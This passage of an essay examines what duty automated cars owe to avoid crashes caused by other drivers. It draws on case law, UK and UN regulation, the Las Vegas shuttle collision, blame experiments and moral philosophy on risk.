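Most of these authorities concern people who come from the side or the front. There is less case law on danger from behind, but two trial decisions from British Columbia show that the driver in front can also be at fault. In Borgiford v Thue, which the blog BC Injury Law describes, a timid driver was overtaking slow lorries on a steep hill at 85 km/h in a 110 zone. Another driver came up fast from behind, clipped one of the lorries and lost control, and his passengers were apparently very badly hurt. The judge found the speeding driver clearly negligent, but also found the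 timid driver negligent for not passing the lorries as quickly as possible.

This is close to the duty to speed up that the designers of RSS rejected. It was a modest version, since the slow driver was travelling 25 km/h below the limit in the lane that others needed for overtaking. But it shows that a judge could find such a duty workable without a theory of how it fits with every other duty.

According to BC Injury Law's *Can A Motorist Be At Fault For Being Rear-Ended?*, the judge in the other case, Skinner v Guo, found the driver of a stationary car at fault when another driver ran into the back of it on a highway. The stationary driver had apparently hit a coyote, but gave no evidence to explain the stop. The Court of Appeal overturned the decision and ordered a new trial. In any case, the complaint was that the driver had stopped in a live traffic lane, as the Waymo did near the Golden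 Gate Bridge, not that he had failed to escape the collision.

### A tailgater, a weaving car and a driver who gives no sign

The test gives different answers for different kinds of dangerous driver, depending mainly on how early the danger shows.

A tailgater's error is visible the whole time. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s with another car one second behind it. If the automated car brakes hard, the driver behind will probably hit it, and any careful driver who had looked in the mirror would know that. Such a driver would leave more room ahead, as the National Safety Council advises truck drivers to do, and would let the tailgater pass. Under Rule 168 of the British Highway Code, a driver should hold a steady course and speed when someone is trying to overtake, and slow down if necessary to let them pass. The automated car can do all this without exceeding the speed limit,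 and it can still brake hard in an emergency. But if it brakes hard for a plastic bag after a tailgater has been behind it for a minute, it has arguably failed to drive as a competent and careful driver would, even though the tailgater is much more to blame.

A careful driver has no reason to trust a car that is visibly weaving. Someone who has changed lanes three times without signalling may well do so again, so a careful driver would ease off, stay out of the space beside the weaving car and expect it to cut in. Which way it will go next is harder to predict. If the automated car changed lanes suddenly, it could move into the weaving car's path, so the careful response is mostly to leave space and drive predictably.

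With the values used for RSS, the driver on the phone at the red light should have started braking about 3.1 seconds before the impact. Until then the approach looks like any other. A human in the stationary car who checks the mirror every 5 to 8 seconds could easily miss those three seconds. One who did look up in time would have to judge that the other driver was not going to stop, check the next lane and pull into it from a standstill. That is surely an extraordinary step in the sense used in Salaam, so a human who stayed put would have breached no duty.

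Upson is consistent with this conclusion, even though drivers know from experience that people run into the back of cars at traffic lights. That general experience is very little evidence about whether the next car to arrive will do so. It can justify low-risk precautions that a driver takes every time, such as slowing down gradually so that the brake lights show for longer. Swerving into another lane is itself risky, so a driver needs some evidence about the particular car approaching to justify it.

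### How regulators adopted the human standard

The competent and careful driver was one of three standards on which the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted before their 2022 report. The others required an automated car to be as safe as a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The 2022 report's contents page also lists the view that all three standards were too low. The Commissions left the choice to ministers.

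Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before a car may drive itself on British roads, it must pass a test of whether it can do so "safely and legally". When applying the test, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. These principles must be designed to make automated cars' safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall than they would be without automated cars.

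The Department for Transport published a draft statement in June 2026, which chooses "equivalent" and treats it as a minimum. Three of its ten principles bear most directly on other people's errors:

- Under principle 3, cars should "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively". This includes "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm".
- Under principle 5, they should behave in a way that other road users understand, and signal their intentions clearly.
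- Under principle 6, they should seek to minimise risk to their occupants and to other road users, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.

Principle 3 covers both existing and potential hazards, and makes no exception for hazards that are somebody else's fault or come from behind. Principle 1 also matters when another driver is tailgating, because it requires cars to follow the Highway Code, including the rule about letting others overtake.

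The draft is not yet law. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final version is due before Parliament in 2027, as the minister announced in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026). The whole framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). Ministers could also use the principles later, when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a penalty.

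Governments at the United Nations have written the same standard into two parallel documents. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where authorities must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, as in Europe. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a separate treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The British consultation quotes the regulation's general concept, which requires the system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

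The draft global regulation that a UN working party approved in January 2026 has more specific wording. Its first requirement, as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The system must also "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. When it cannot avoid a collision, it must "aim to mitigate its severity".

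The rule against causing a collision could also follow from the most limited view. The duty to detect and respond is wider, since it depends on whether an event is relevant to driving, not on who is to blame. A car closing at 20 m/s from behind is plainly relevant. The duty to mitigate also fills a gap in RSS, because a car required to reduce the severity of a crash should pull away when the light turns green, even if it will still be hit.

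The effect of these words will depend on how authorities interpret "cause". SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to clarify the rule against causing collisions, would require manufacturers to analyse and explain every collision involving their system during real-world or confirmatory testing before approval. But they would not have to show that they had dealt with the problem unless the system had played a role in causing the collision. If an inattentive driver hit a stationary test car, the manufacturer could explain the collision without changing the software.

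The two documents have different legal status. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, established the global regulation by consensus on 24 June 2026, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation binds nobody directly, because each country must now begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own rules, though US regulators may still borrow from it.

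Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

### The human driver as a set of numbers

An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 from 2020, gives a precise version of the standard. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation's guidance includes a model for deciding what is preventable, in which a competent and careful driver perceives a risk, decides to brake and then brakes.

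In one example of a cut-in, the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) when a car in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, starts to move across in front of it. The model driver perceives the risk once the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the other car keeps a constant speed, the gap shrinks as follows.

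| Stage | Duration | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds are equal | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | about 2.8 s | about 21 m |

The model driver avoids the crash if the gap is more than about 21 metres when the drift becomes noticeable, so the automated system must avoid it too. With a smaller gap, the crash counts as unpreventable by this measure.

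If the gap is 15 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 9 m/s. An automated car that began braking after 0.2 seconds instead of the driver's 1.15, and braked in the same way, would stop closing after about 11.5 metres, with 3.5 metres to spare. Evaluation and delay use up more than half of the model driver's 21 metres before braking begins, so a system could be much slower than the technology allows and still match the human.

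The model's clock also starts only when the other car drifts, so it ignores how that car was being driven before, which matters a good deal in court. If the other driver has been weaving for the last kilometre, a careful human would already have slowed down and left a larger gap, and the Swiss statute would have required them to take special care. Regulators could correct this by starting the clock at the first visible sign of misconduct, but they would then have to define those signs.

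In the regulation's three critical scenarios, another vehicle cuts in ahead, moves out of the lane to reveal something slower, or brakes in front. None involves danger from behind. Vehicles behind matter mainly when the automated car changes lanes and might get in their way. The guidance gives no perception time, delay or manoeuvre for a car approaching too fast from behind in the same lane, so it cannot be used to determine which front-to-rear crashes the car in front could have prevented.

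Regulation No. 185 does not provide the missing numbers. It relies more on audits, monitoring in service and the manufacturer's safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could include the distracted driver at the red light in its safety case, and an authority could ask why if it did not, but neither could point to a fixed test.

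### A standard that courts already know how to apply

The best argument for the human standard is that it can be enforced one crash at a time. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated-car safety, made this argument in 2023 in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* and *Winning the Imitation Game*. They propose that the law treat the computer as a driver with a duty of care and hold the manufacturer responsible for any breach.

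Widen and Koopman mainly object to judging automated cars only by fleet averages. A fleet might cause fewer deaths than human drivers would and still kill people whom any attentive human driver would have avoided killing. It might also shift risk onto one group, such as pedestrians. A good average does not excuse harm to a particular victim, just as a human driver cannot escape liability by pointing to twenty years without a crash. Widen and Koopman would therefore compare the car's driving in each crash it causes with what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done. The manufacturer would be liable for how the car drove if it did worse than that driver would have, but not if it did at least as well.

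Their proposal also spares the victim a difficult lawsuit. Under product liability, an injured person may have to prove a defect in software that only the manufacturer fully understands, which requires expensive experts. Under negligence, the court considers how the car behaved on the road, and judges and juries have long experience comparing a driver's behaviour with a reasonable person's. Insurers and other drivers also know roughly what to expect.

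Regulators find the standard harder to apply than courts do, because they must decide before the car goes on the road, while a court can apply the standard after a crash without having defined it in advance. When the British government consulted on an earlier version of the standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it, and many wanted to know what it meant. Participants in six public workshops later found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. They could easily describe careful driving, but they described how the driver behaves rather than what results.

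Officials have tried several ways to define a competent and careful driver. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on lane-keeping systems, defines one as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use in driving tests. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Early British fleets will be too small to establish whether they meet such a target, and crash figures become available only after the decision to allow the cars on the road.

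The UN's experts have largely left manufacturers to decide how to define a competent and careful driver. A proposal for the experts' guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a "general concept". Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept. They could compare their system with a model driver or with a list of careful behaviours, and neither approach would be presumed better. This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows which method works best, but it lets a company choose the human driver its car has to match. Waymo's NIEON model, which represents a human whose eyes are always on the conflict, sets a much higher standard than a model of a driver who checks the mirror only occasionally.

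### What the car saw and a human would have missed

A more basic objection is that the standard can excuse an automated car for failing to act on information that a careful human driver would not have had. Suppose the automated car at the red light detects the approaching car early, correctly predicts that it will not stop, and has time to move into an empty lane without endangering anyone. The automated car stays where it is, and its passenger suffers a broken neck. The manufacturer could argue that a careful human would probably not have been looking in the mirror. Few passengers would accept this as a reason for the car to do nothing.

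Some respondents to the British government's call for evidence similarly complained that the human standard was too low for machines with these capabilities. The Department for Transport replied that nobody has defined a higher one, and that requirements beyond the international rules would delay cars that might save lives. This is a reasonable argument about the standard for approving cars, but a weaker answer to the passenger, because an authority can approve cars that match a careful human and still expect each car to act on a danger it has detected.

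The standard avoids much of the objection if "what a careful driver would do in its place" refers to a careful driver who had the information that the car had. The phrase could equally mean a human with human eyes in the same seat, but Walker v Brownlee supports the wider reading, because the duty in that case begins when a driver becomes aware of the danger or ought to have become aware of it. A driver who saw the danger because they happened to be looking in the mirror cannot plead that most people would have been looking elsewhere. Similarly, if the car's records show that it had identified the danger, its manufacturer should not be able to plead that most drivers would have missed it.

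The wider reading changes what the car is taken to know, but not how well it must act on that knowledge. Under Walker v Brownlee, the car must still respond as a reasonably careful and skilful driver would, and under Salaam a driver is excused for lacking exceptional proficiency. A car that detects the danger three seconds away might have to sound its horn or move into an obviously empty lane, since a careful person with the same warning could do so. It would not have to steer between two moving vehicles with half a metre to spare, even if its controls were good enough, unless the law also requires those with superior skill to use it.

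## The view that the car must do everything its sensors and controls allow

On the most demanding of the four views, the car's own abilities determine how much it must do. The argument has four steps:

1. What anyone ought to do to prevent harm depends on what they can know and what they can do.
2. An automated car can know and do more than a human driver, because it watches every direction at once and reacts faster.
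3. An automated car therefore ought to prevent more harm than a human driver.
4. Another driver's fault does not cancel this duty when avoiding the crash is cheap and safe.

Few people would dispute the first step. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015) rely on it in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* when they discuss people who are supposed to take over from an automated car in an emergency. They argue that the state may blame such a person for a crash only if the person could be expected to foresee the danger and prevent it.

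But that principle only excuses people who cannot help. It does not imply that everyone who can help must. A strong swimmer can save more people than a weak one, but she is not obliged to spend every afternoon at the beach looking for people to rescue. The third step also requires showing that the other limits on a human driver's duty do not apply to the car.

There is a good case for this view, because courts excuse human drivers from "extraordinary steps" partly on the grounds that their attention is limited. A driver who stares at the mirror is not watching the road ahead, and one who swerves in a panic may hit somebody else. A computer can monitor the road behind without neglecting the road in front, and it does not panic. Two reasons to limit the car's duty remain: a manoeuvre can bring discomfort and risk to passengers and other people, and the car can cause harm by reacting to a danger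 that was never there. The fourth step therefore covers only avoidance that is safe and causes little discomfort.

### The Las Vegas shuttle

On 8 November 2017, an automated shuttle bus in Las Vegas carried passengers for the first time, and a delivery truck hit it the same day. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minor, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the collision in detail.

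According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), the truck was reversing into an alley. The shuttle detected it from 45 metres away and tracked it continuously. Navya, the manufacturer, had programmed the shuttle to stop 3 metres from any obstacle, and it did so. The truck kept coming while the attendant and passengers waved at its driver. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit it.

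The truck took 11 seconds to cover 3 metres, which is about a fifth of walking pace. A reporter riding in the automated vehicle, writing for Digital Trends (2017), looked back and saw about 20 feet (6 metres) of empty street. At the truck's average speed, backing up over that distance would have given the truck driver more than 20 extra seconds to notice the vehicle. The reporter thought most human drivers would have reversed, or at least sounded the horn.

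He also wondered whether the shuttle could sense anything behind it. It could, because two of its lidars gave an all-round view. Either end could also serve as the front, but the software could only follow a mapped path and had no response to an obstacle coming towards it. Just before the shuttle came to rest, the attendant pressed an emergency button that turned off the motor and applied the brakes. Moving the shuttle after that would have required the hand-held controller, which also worked the horn and was in a storage compartment. A passenger told CBS News, in *First Driverless Shuttle Bus Crashes 2 Hours After Being Launched*, that the shuttle ought to have a horn. It did have one, but nobody could reach the controller in time to use it. An audio recording does contain some kind of signal before the impact, but the NTSB does not identify it.

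The operator argued that the shuttle had stopped exactly as it was supposed to. Stopping would be enough under the basic rules of RSS, though the fifth rule would have required the shuttle to back away. The police cited the truck driver for reversing the wrong way into a one-way alley.

The NTSB does not assign fault, but it determines a probable cause. It named the truck driver's decision to back into the alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away for him to finish. It also listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing factor. The investigators therefore treated a missed chance to avoid the crash as part of its cause, even though the truck driver had created the danger. They attributed that missed chance to how the operator had equipped the attendant, and made no finding that the software should have reversed the shuttle.

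The truck driver had watched the shuttle turn into the street, although early news reports said he had not seen it. He knew that it was automated and assumed that it would stop at a "reasonable" distance. He then looked the other way because a pedestrian was in the alley. Since he was relying on the shuttle to keep clear of him, the simplest precaution may have been for it to stop 10 metres away instead of 3, which would not have required a horn or reverse gear.

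Scientific American's *Redefining “Safety” for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay by a researcher who builds such vehicles, concludes that they must be "the ultimate defensive driver". One of its examples is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017. A driver turned left across three lanes, two of them full of stopped traffic, and hit an automated Uber that was passing the queue at 38 mph in the third. The essay suggests that a human driver might have realised that the queue could hide a turning car, and slowed down.

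Both crashes are good evidence against the view that a car need only follow the rules. They are weaker evidence for the ability-based view, because an ordinary careful human might have done better than the machine in both, and the shuttle would also fail a standard based on what such a human would do.

The two views differ only when the automated car would detect a danger that a human driver would miss. Suppose the red light protects an empty pedestrian crossing and there is no side street. The driver on the phone is approaching from behind, and the next lane is empty. A careful human who didn't notice the approaching driver would breach no duty by staying put. The automated car detects the driver and can move over without sending them into anyone, so the ability-based view requires it to move.

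The car must probably also move under the wider reading of the human standard, which assumes that the careful driver knows everything the car has detected. The two views then differ on whether the car had to be monitoring for the danger in the first place, and on whether it must perform manoeuvres that require more than human skill.

### Superior skill in the law

American law has addressed both points, though for people. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 1965 and that courts often follow. Under its section 289, everyone must recognise the risks that a reasonable person would recognise with ordinary attention and perception, and those who have "superior attention, perception, memory, knowledge, intelligence, and judgment" must use that too. Section 12 of the Restatement (Third), in a volume from 2010, only treats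 above-average skills or knowledge as circumstances to take into account when deciding whether someone acted as a reasonably careful person would. Superior skill is therefore relevant, but nobody is required to use all of it all the time.

If section 289 applied to an automated car, it would cover a danger behind the car that most people would miss. But the law does not generally treat a computer as a person with duties, so a court would have to either accept something like Widen and Koopman's proposal to treat the computer as a driver or apply the section to the manufacturer, which knows better than anyone what its system can detect.

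An older doctrine, last clear chance, deals with the other driver's fault. It grew out of Davies v Mann, an 1842 English case in which the plaintiff left his donkey on the highway with its front feet tied together, and the defendant's wagon, going too fast, hit and killed it. At the time, a plaintiff whose own negligence contributed to an accident normally recovered nothing. The court still let the plaintiff recover, because the wagon driver could have avoided the donkey with ordinary care. One judge remarked that otherwise a man might justify driving over someone asleep in the road. American courts developed the case into the doctrine that the party with the final opportunity to prevent the harm had to take it.

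Section 480 of the Restatement (Second) applies the doctrine to a plaintiff who is merely inattentive, like the driver on the phone. Such a plaintiff can recover only if the defendant actually knew of the situation, had reason to realise that the plaintiff was not paying attention, and then carelessly failed to use the remaining opportunity to avoid the harm. A human driver who never looked in the mirror would not have known of the situation and so would escape liability, but an automated car might be liable if its records show that it tracked the other car's approach and predicted that the driver would not brake.

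Last clear chance now survives mainly in the few American jurisdictions where a plaintiff's own negligence still bars the whole claim. Elsewhere, courts divide the damages according to each side's share of the fault. This suits the ability-based view better, because the old doctrine put the entire loss on whoever had the last opportunity to avoid the crash. Few people would want the maker of a stationary car to pay for all the damage when a driver on the phone hits it. If courts divide the damages, the driver can pay most of them and the manufacturer a little.

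German law comes closest to a test of whether the best possible driver would have avoided the crash. When two motor vehicles collide, the keeper of each can be liable for part of the damage without being at fault, because motor vehicles are dangerous. A keeper escapes this liability by proving that the collision was an "unavoidable event", which requires that both keeper and driver took every care the circumstances called for. Courts compare the driver with an ideal driver, who has far more presence of mind and foresight than the law of negligence demands. They also ask whether an ideal driver would have got into the dangerous position at all. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice held that someone driving faster than the recommended 130 km/h on a motorway cannot normally call a collision unavoidable, even where the higher speed is legal. Such a driver must show that the crash would also have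 happened at 130 km/h, with similarly serious results.

The ideal-driver test separates avoidability from fault. A keeper who fails it has not necessarily done anything wrong, but may have to contribute to the damages. The court can still reduce that contribution to nothing if the other driver's fault was serious enough. The test could therefore hold an automated car to a very high standard without implying that its maker was careless each time the car falls short. But the ideal driver has always been a human being, so German judges would have to decide whether the standard for an automated car should assume that it has lidar.

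When the car is a taxi, its passenger may have a stronger claim than other road users. Section 2100 of California's Civil Code requires anyone who carries people for reward to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety. If this applies to driverless taxis, as it arguably should, the taxi company owes the passenger more than ordinary care, whoever created the danger.

### Easy rescue and the reckless driver

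Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) describes a simple case for a duty that comes from ability alone. Someone walks past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. The passer-by did not push the child in, but ought to wade in and help anyway, since muddy clothes matter little compared with a life. Many people who reject Singer's conclusions about giving to famine relief still agree that the passer-by ought to help.

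The automated car at the empty pedestrian crossing is in a similar position. It did not create the danger but can end it, and its passenger would only feel a small jolt and lose a few seconds. The burden on the rescuer is what usually limits duties of rescue. That burden is smaller for the car than for a person, because the car has no fear to overcome and gives up nothing by keeping watch.

English and American law generally do not punish someone who walks past a child drowning in a pond, although German criminal law can. The common-law rule does not show that a car may stay put when it could avoid a dangerous driver, because the rule excuses strangers with no prior relationship to the person in danger, and anyone who drives on a public road already owes other road users a duty of care. An opponent can answer that a stationary car is doing nothing dangerous, and that a pedestrian about to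 be run over owes the driver no duty to jump out of the way. That seems right for a pedestrian who is alone, but it is less convincing for one who is carrying somebody else's child, and a car with a passenger is closer to the second case.

The driver on the phone also differs from the child in the pond, because the driver chose to take the risk. Philosophers who write about equality have argued over whether such people lose their claim to help. In a 1995 article, Marc Fleurbaey imagined Bert, who rides his motorcycle recklessly without a helmet, has no insurance and is badly hurt in a crash that is his own fault. In Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), an ambulance crew learns that an injured driver caused the collision and is uninsured, and leaves him to die by the road. Fleurbaey and Anderson used these examples to discredit theories on which people must bear every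 consequence of their choices, since hardly anyone can accept leaving Bert or the driver without help.

So reckless people still have a claim to easy rescue, though their recklessness may well reduce how much others have to give up for them. If the automated car could save the driver on the phone only by putting its own passenger in serious danger, it would be hard to explain why the passenger should accept that. Anderson's ambulance crew does not face that choice, and neither does a car that can move into an empty lane.

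Most crashes also endanger people other than the reckless driver. The automated car's passenger has done nothing wrong, and there may be a child in the back of the other car. Even if the driver on the phone had lost every claim to protection, the automated car would still have to move to protect these other people.

### Experiments on blame

If ability creates duty, one would expect people to blame an automated car for a crash it could have avoided, even if someone else was at fault. De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, in three experiments with about 5,500 people. Participants read about crashes in which the vehicle that was not at fault was either automated or driven by a person. They held the maker of the automated car more liable than either the maker of the human-driven car or its driver. They focused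 on the automated car and were then more likely to imagine how it could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

People normally assign blame this way. According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a politics study that summarises the psychology, people blame someone more if that person could easily have done something to make the harm much less likely. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues) found in an experiment with 2,647 people that "prevention effort" strongly influenced blame for crashes. It also found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers when the details of the accident were left open.

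The participants in the De Freitas experiments, however, reacted to how noticeable the automated car was, which does not make a car any better able to avoid a crash. If people imagine a better manoeuvre for one car and not the other only because one is a novelty, they are making a mistake, even if that manoeuvre is possible. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) suggests another source of error, which is that nearly all drivers believe they are better than average and so compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves.

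Some experiments suggest that people assign blame according to a human or automated driver's ability, or at least what they believe about it. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, described the same road accidents with either an automated car or a human driver. People blamed the automated car more in five of six scenarios but the human more in the sixth, which a general prejudice against machines would not explain. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers traced this reversal to a danger that a human was better placed to foresee.

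This view also would not explain how people assign blame when a person and a computer share the driving. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that almost 5,000 people, when asked about crashes in which both had made mistakes, blamed the human more.

But how much people blame a driver often doesn't depend on how able the driver was to prevent the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants blamed the driver just as much even when they accepted that automation had left the driver less able to intervene. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 people each read six stories in which a human or a machine made a mistake and crashed. They blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistakes (p = .014), though the effect was small. The published statistics imply that the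 type of driver accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in blame. Participants also blamed both kinds of driver more for mistakes in simple situations than in complex ones, as one would expect if they cared how easily the driver could have done better.

The clearest sign of bias comes from judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 967 trial judges descriptions of crashes that were identical except for who or what was driving. According to figures published on the Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, two-thirds of the judges who considered an automated car put at least half the fault on it, compared with half of those who considered a human-driven car. Rachlinski and Wistrich concede that this might be reasonable, and a believer in the ability-based view would say that the car should have done better. But the car's abilities cannot justify their second finding, in which the pedestrian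 was blameless and the judges had only to set compensation for identical injuries. The judges awarded an average of $340,000 when the car was automated, 40 percent more than the $243,000 they awarded when a person was driving.

The experiments support the first step of the argument as a description of how people think, because most people do ask whether someone could have prevented a harm. But they give no reason to trust people's answers about automated cars. Only the De Freitas experiments concern a car that was not at fault, and in those the extra blame came from where participants directed their attention. To apply the ability-based view fairly, a court would need evidence of what the car could have done.

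### Hindsight, better sensors and false alarms

Even with such evidence, almost any crash looks avoidable afterwards. Kamin and Rachlinski measured this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent said yes. They told another group that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57 percent found the city negligent. Automated cars add to the problem because engineers can replay their recordings until they find a manoeuvre that would have worked.

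The same recordings also offer a remedy, because they show what the car had detected at each moment and how likely it had estimated a collision to be, which a human driver's memory cannot supply. A court can ask what the car should have done with the information it had at the time, without considering the outcome. Better still, an expert can run the software on a thousand similar approaches, most of which ended with the other driver braking normally, and check whether the proposed manoeuvre would have been sensible in all of them.

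Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, conclude that manufacturers are right to be concerned about liability, and warn that a greater ability to avoid crashes may make them liable even for crashes their cars did not cause. This could discourage better sensing. Suppose that drivers run into the back of a company's cars 100 times a year, and the company pays nothing because the other driver is always at fault. The company then improves the cars' rear sensors. The cars avoid 60 of the crashes, and a court finds that they could have avoided 10 of the remaining 40. The company now has to help pay for those 10 crashes, while most of the savings from the 60 avoided crashes go to the other drivers and their insurers.

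The objection works only if a company can escape the duty by leaving the sensors out. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an American appeal court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio sets would have brought them a weather warning, but few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. If courts treated rear sensing in the same way, a company could not avoid the duty by omitting it. Section 289 similarly sets a minimum for everybody and requires more of those who can do more. Under this approach, however, somebody must decide which sensors a car ought to have, because its existing equipment no longer settles how far its duty extends.

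False alarms are the firmest limit on what the car "could have" done. At the red light, it could have avoided the driver on the phone by changing lanes whenever anyone behind it braked a little late. But it would then have changed lanes many times a day for drivers who were about to stop, and it would eventually have hit someone. The test is therefore whether the car could have followed a rule that would have prevented this crash without causing more harm on all the other occasions when the same signs appeared.

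Hand's later formula for negligence, from a case of 1947, can express such a rule. Suppose that a certain pattern of approach ends in a crash with probability $p$, that a manoeuvre would prevent harm $H$ when it does, and that carrying out the manoeuvre costs $C$ on average, including the risk to other people. The car should act when

$$pH > C$$

If the car responds whenever it sees the pattern, it incurs $C$ every time but prevents $H$ only in the fraction $p$ of cases. For sounding the horn, $C$ is small, so the car should do it even when a crash is fairly unlikely. Moving into the next lane has a larger $C$ and requires a higher probability. At an ordinary junction, $C$ also includes the danger to people on the crossing street, which the car can estimate because it can see them too.

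The formula also shows why foreseeability, the usual legal limit, does not keep the duty fixed. Tort law uses foreseeability to keep liability within a reasonable scope, as Kraus, Boggess and colleagues explain in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, but what a car can foresee depends on how well it predicts. When a better system learns to pick out the drivers who will not brake, $p$ rises for the approaches it flags, and the car becomes obliged to make manoeuvres that were too risky with the previous year's software.

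## The view that those who create danger should bear the cost of avoiding it

Hand's formula gives a burden the same weight whoever bears it. If an automated car brakes hard to avoid a speeding driver, its passenger may hit the seat in front. If it swerves, it may knock down a cyclist or force a driver in the next lane off the road. None of these people did anything wrong, yet the speeding driver gets part of the benefit. The last of the four views holds that this is unfair even when it reduces total harm, because dangerous drivers impose the burden of their choice on people who had no part in it.

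People who hold this view think that when somebody has to bear a risk, it should as far as possible be whoever created it. They need not think that reckless drivers deserve to get hurt.

### Who loses the right to protection

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), describes three students who race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop in time and can either hit the students or steer onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Steering towards the man would endanger one life instead of three, but Kauppinen argues it would be wrong because the students' recklessness is the only reason anybody is in danger.

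In Kauppinen's terms, the students are liable to the harm, meaning that they have lost their right not to suffer it, not that they deserve it. People become liable when they voluntarily do something they could have known would create a real risk, despite having a reasonable alternative. Kauppinen then changes the case so that the three people are marathon runners whom misleading signs have sent off a closed course. The physical danger is the same, but the runners could not have known about it. They therefore keep their rights, and the driver should steer towards the one pedestrian to spare the three.

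Kauppinen concludes that anyone who can shift a risk from people who are not liable onto people who are must normally do so, and must not shift it the other way. He defends this rule by asking who could reasonably object to it. The students could have avoided the danger by walking home, so they have a weaker complaint than Sven would have against a rule that sends a truck towards him.

The driver on the phone is liable on this account, but a driver having a first, unforeseeable seizure is not. The user of the automated car may be slightly liable too. Kauppinen imagines a well-maintained automated car that goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather or fall into a ravine with its user. The user chose to travel by car, knowing that cars can endanger people, so by default the programmer should put more of the risk on the user. Kauppinen suggests a lottery in which the user bears the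 risk four times out of five. A human driver might have a right to favour their own life, but a programmer is a third party and has no such right to favour the user.

At the red light, neither the passenger nor the people on the crossing street created the danger. Kauppinen would minimise serious harm to people who are not liable. The automated car should therefore stay where it is if a crash in the junction is likely to be worse than one from behind.

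Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) proposed similar protection for bystanders. Under its ninth rule, parties who help to create the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". The protection depends on whether someone is involved, not on whether they are at fault. A pedestrian on the pavement is clearly not involved, but a careful driver in the next lane creates some traffic risk, as a speeding driver does. The rule does not make clear whether a cyclist counts as involved.

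The Commission thought that programming cars to reduce the number of victims could be justified if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who those few will be. A policy of swerving onto the pavement to escape speeding drivers would fail that test, because it would make passengers safer and pedestrians less safe. The Commission also wanted cars to act before such a conflict arose, and its fifth rule calls for them to drive in a "defensive and anticipatory manner".

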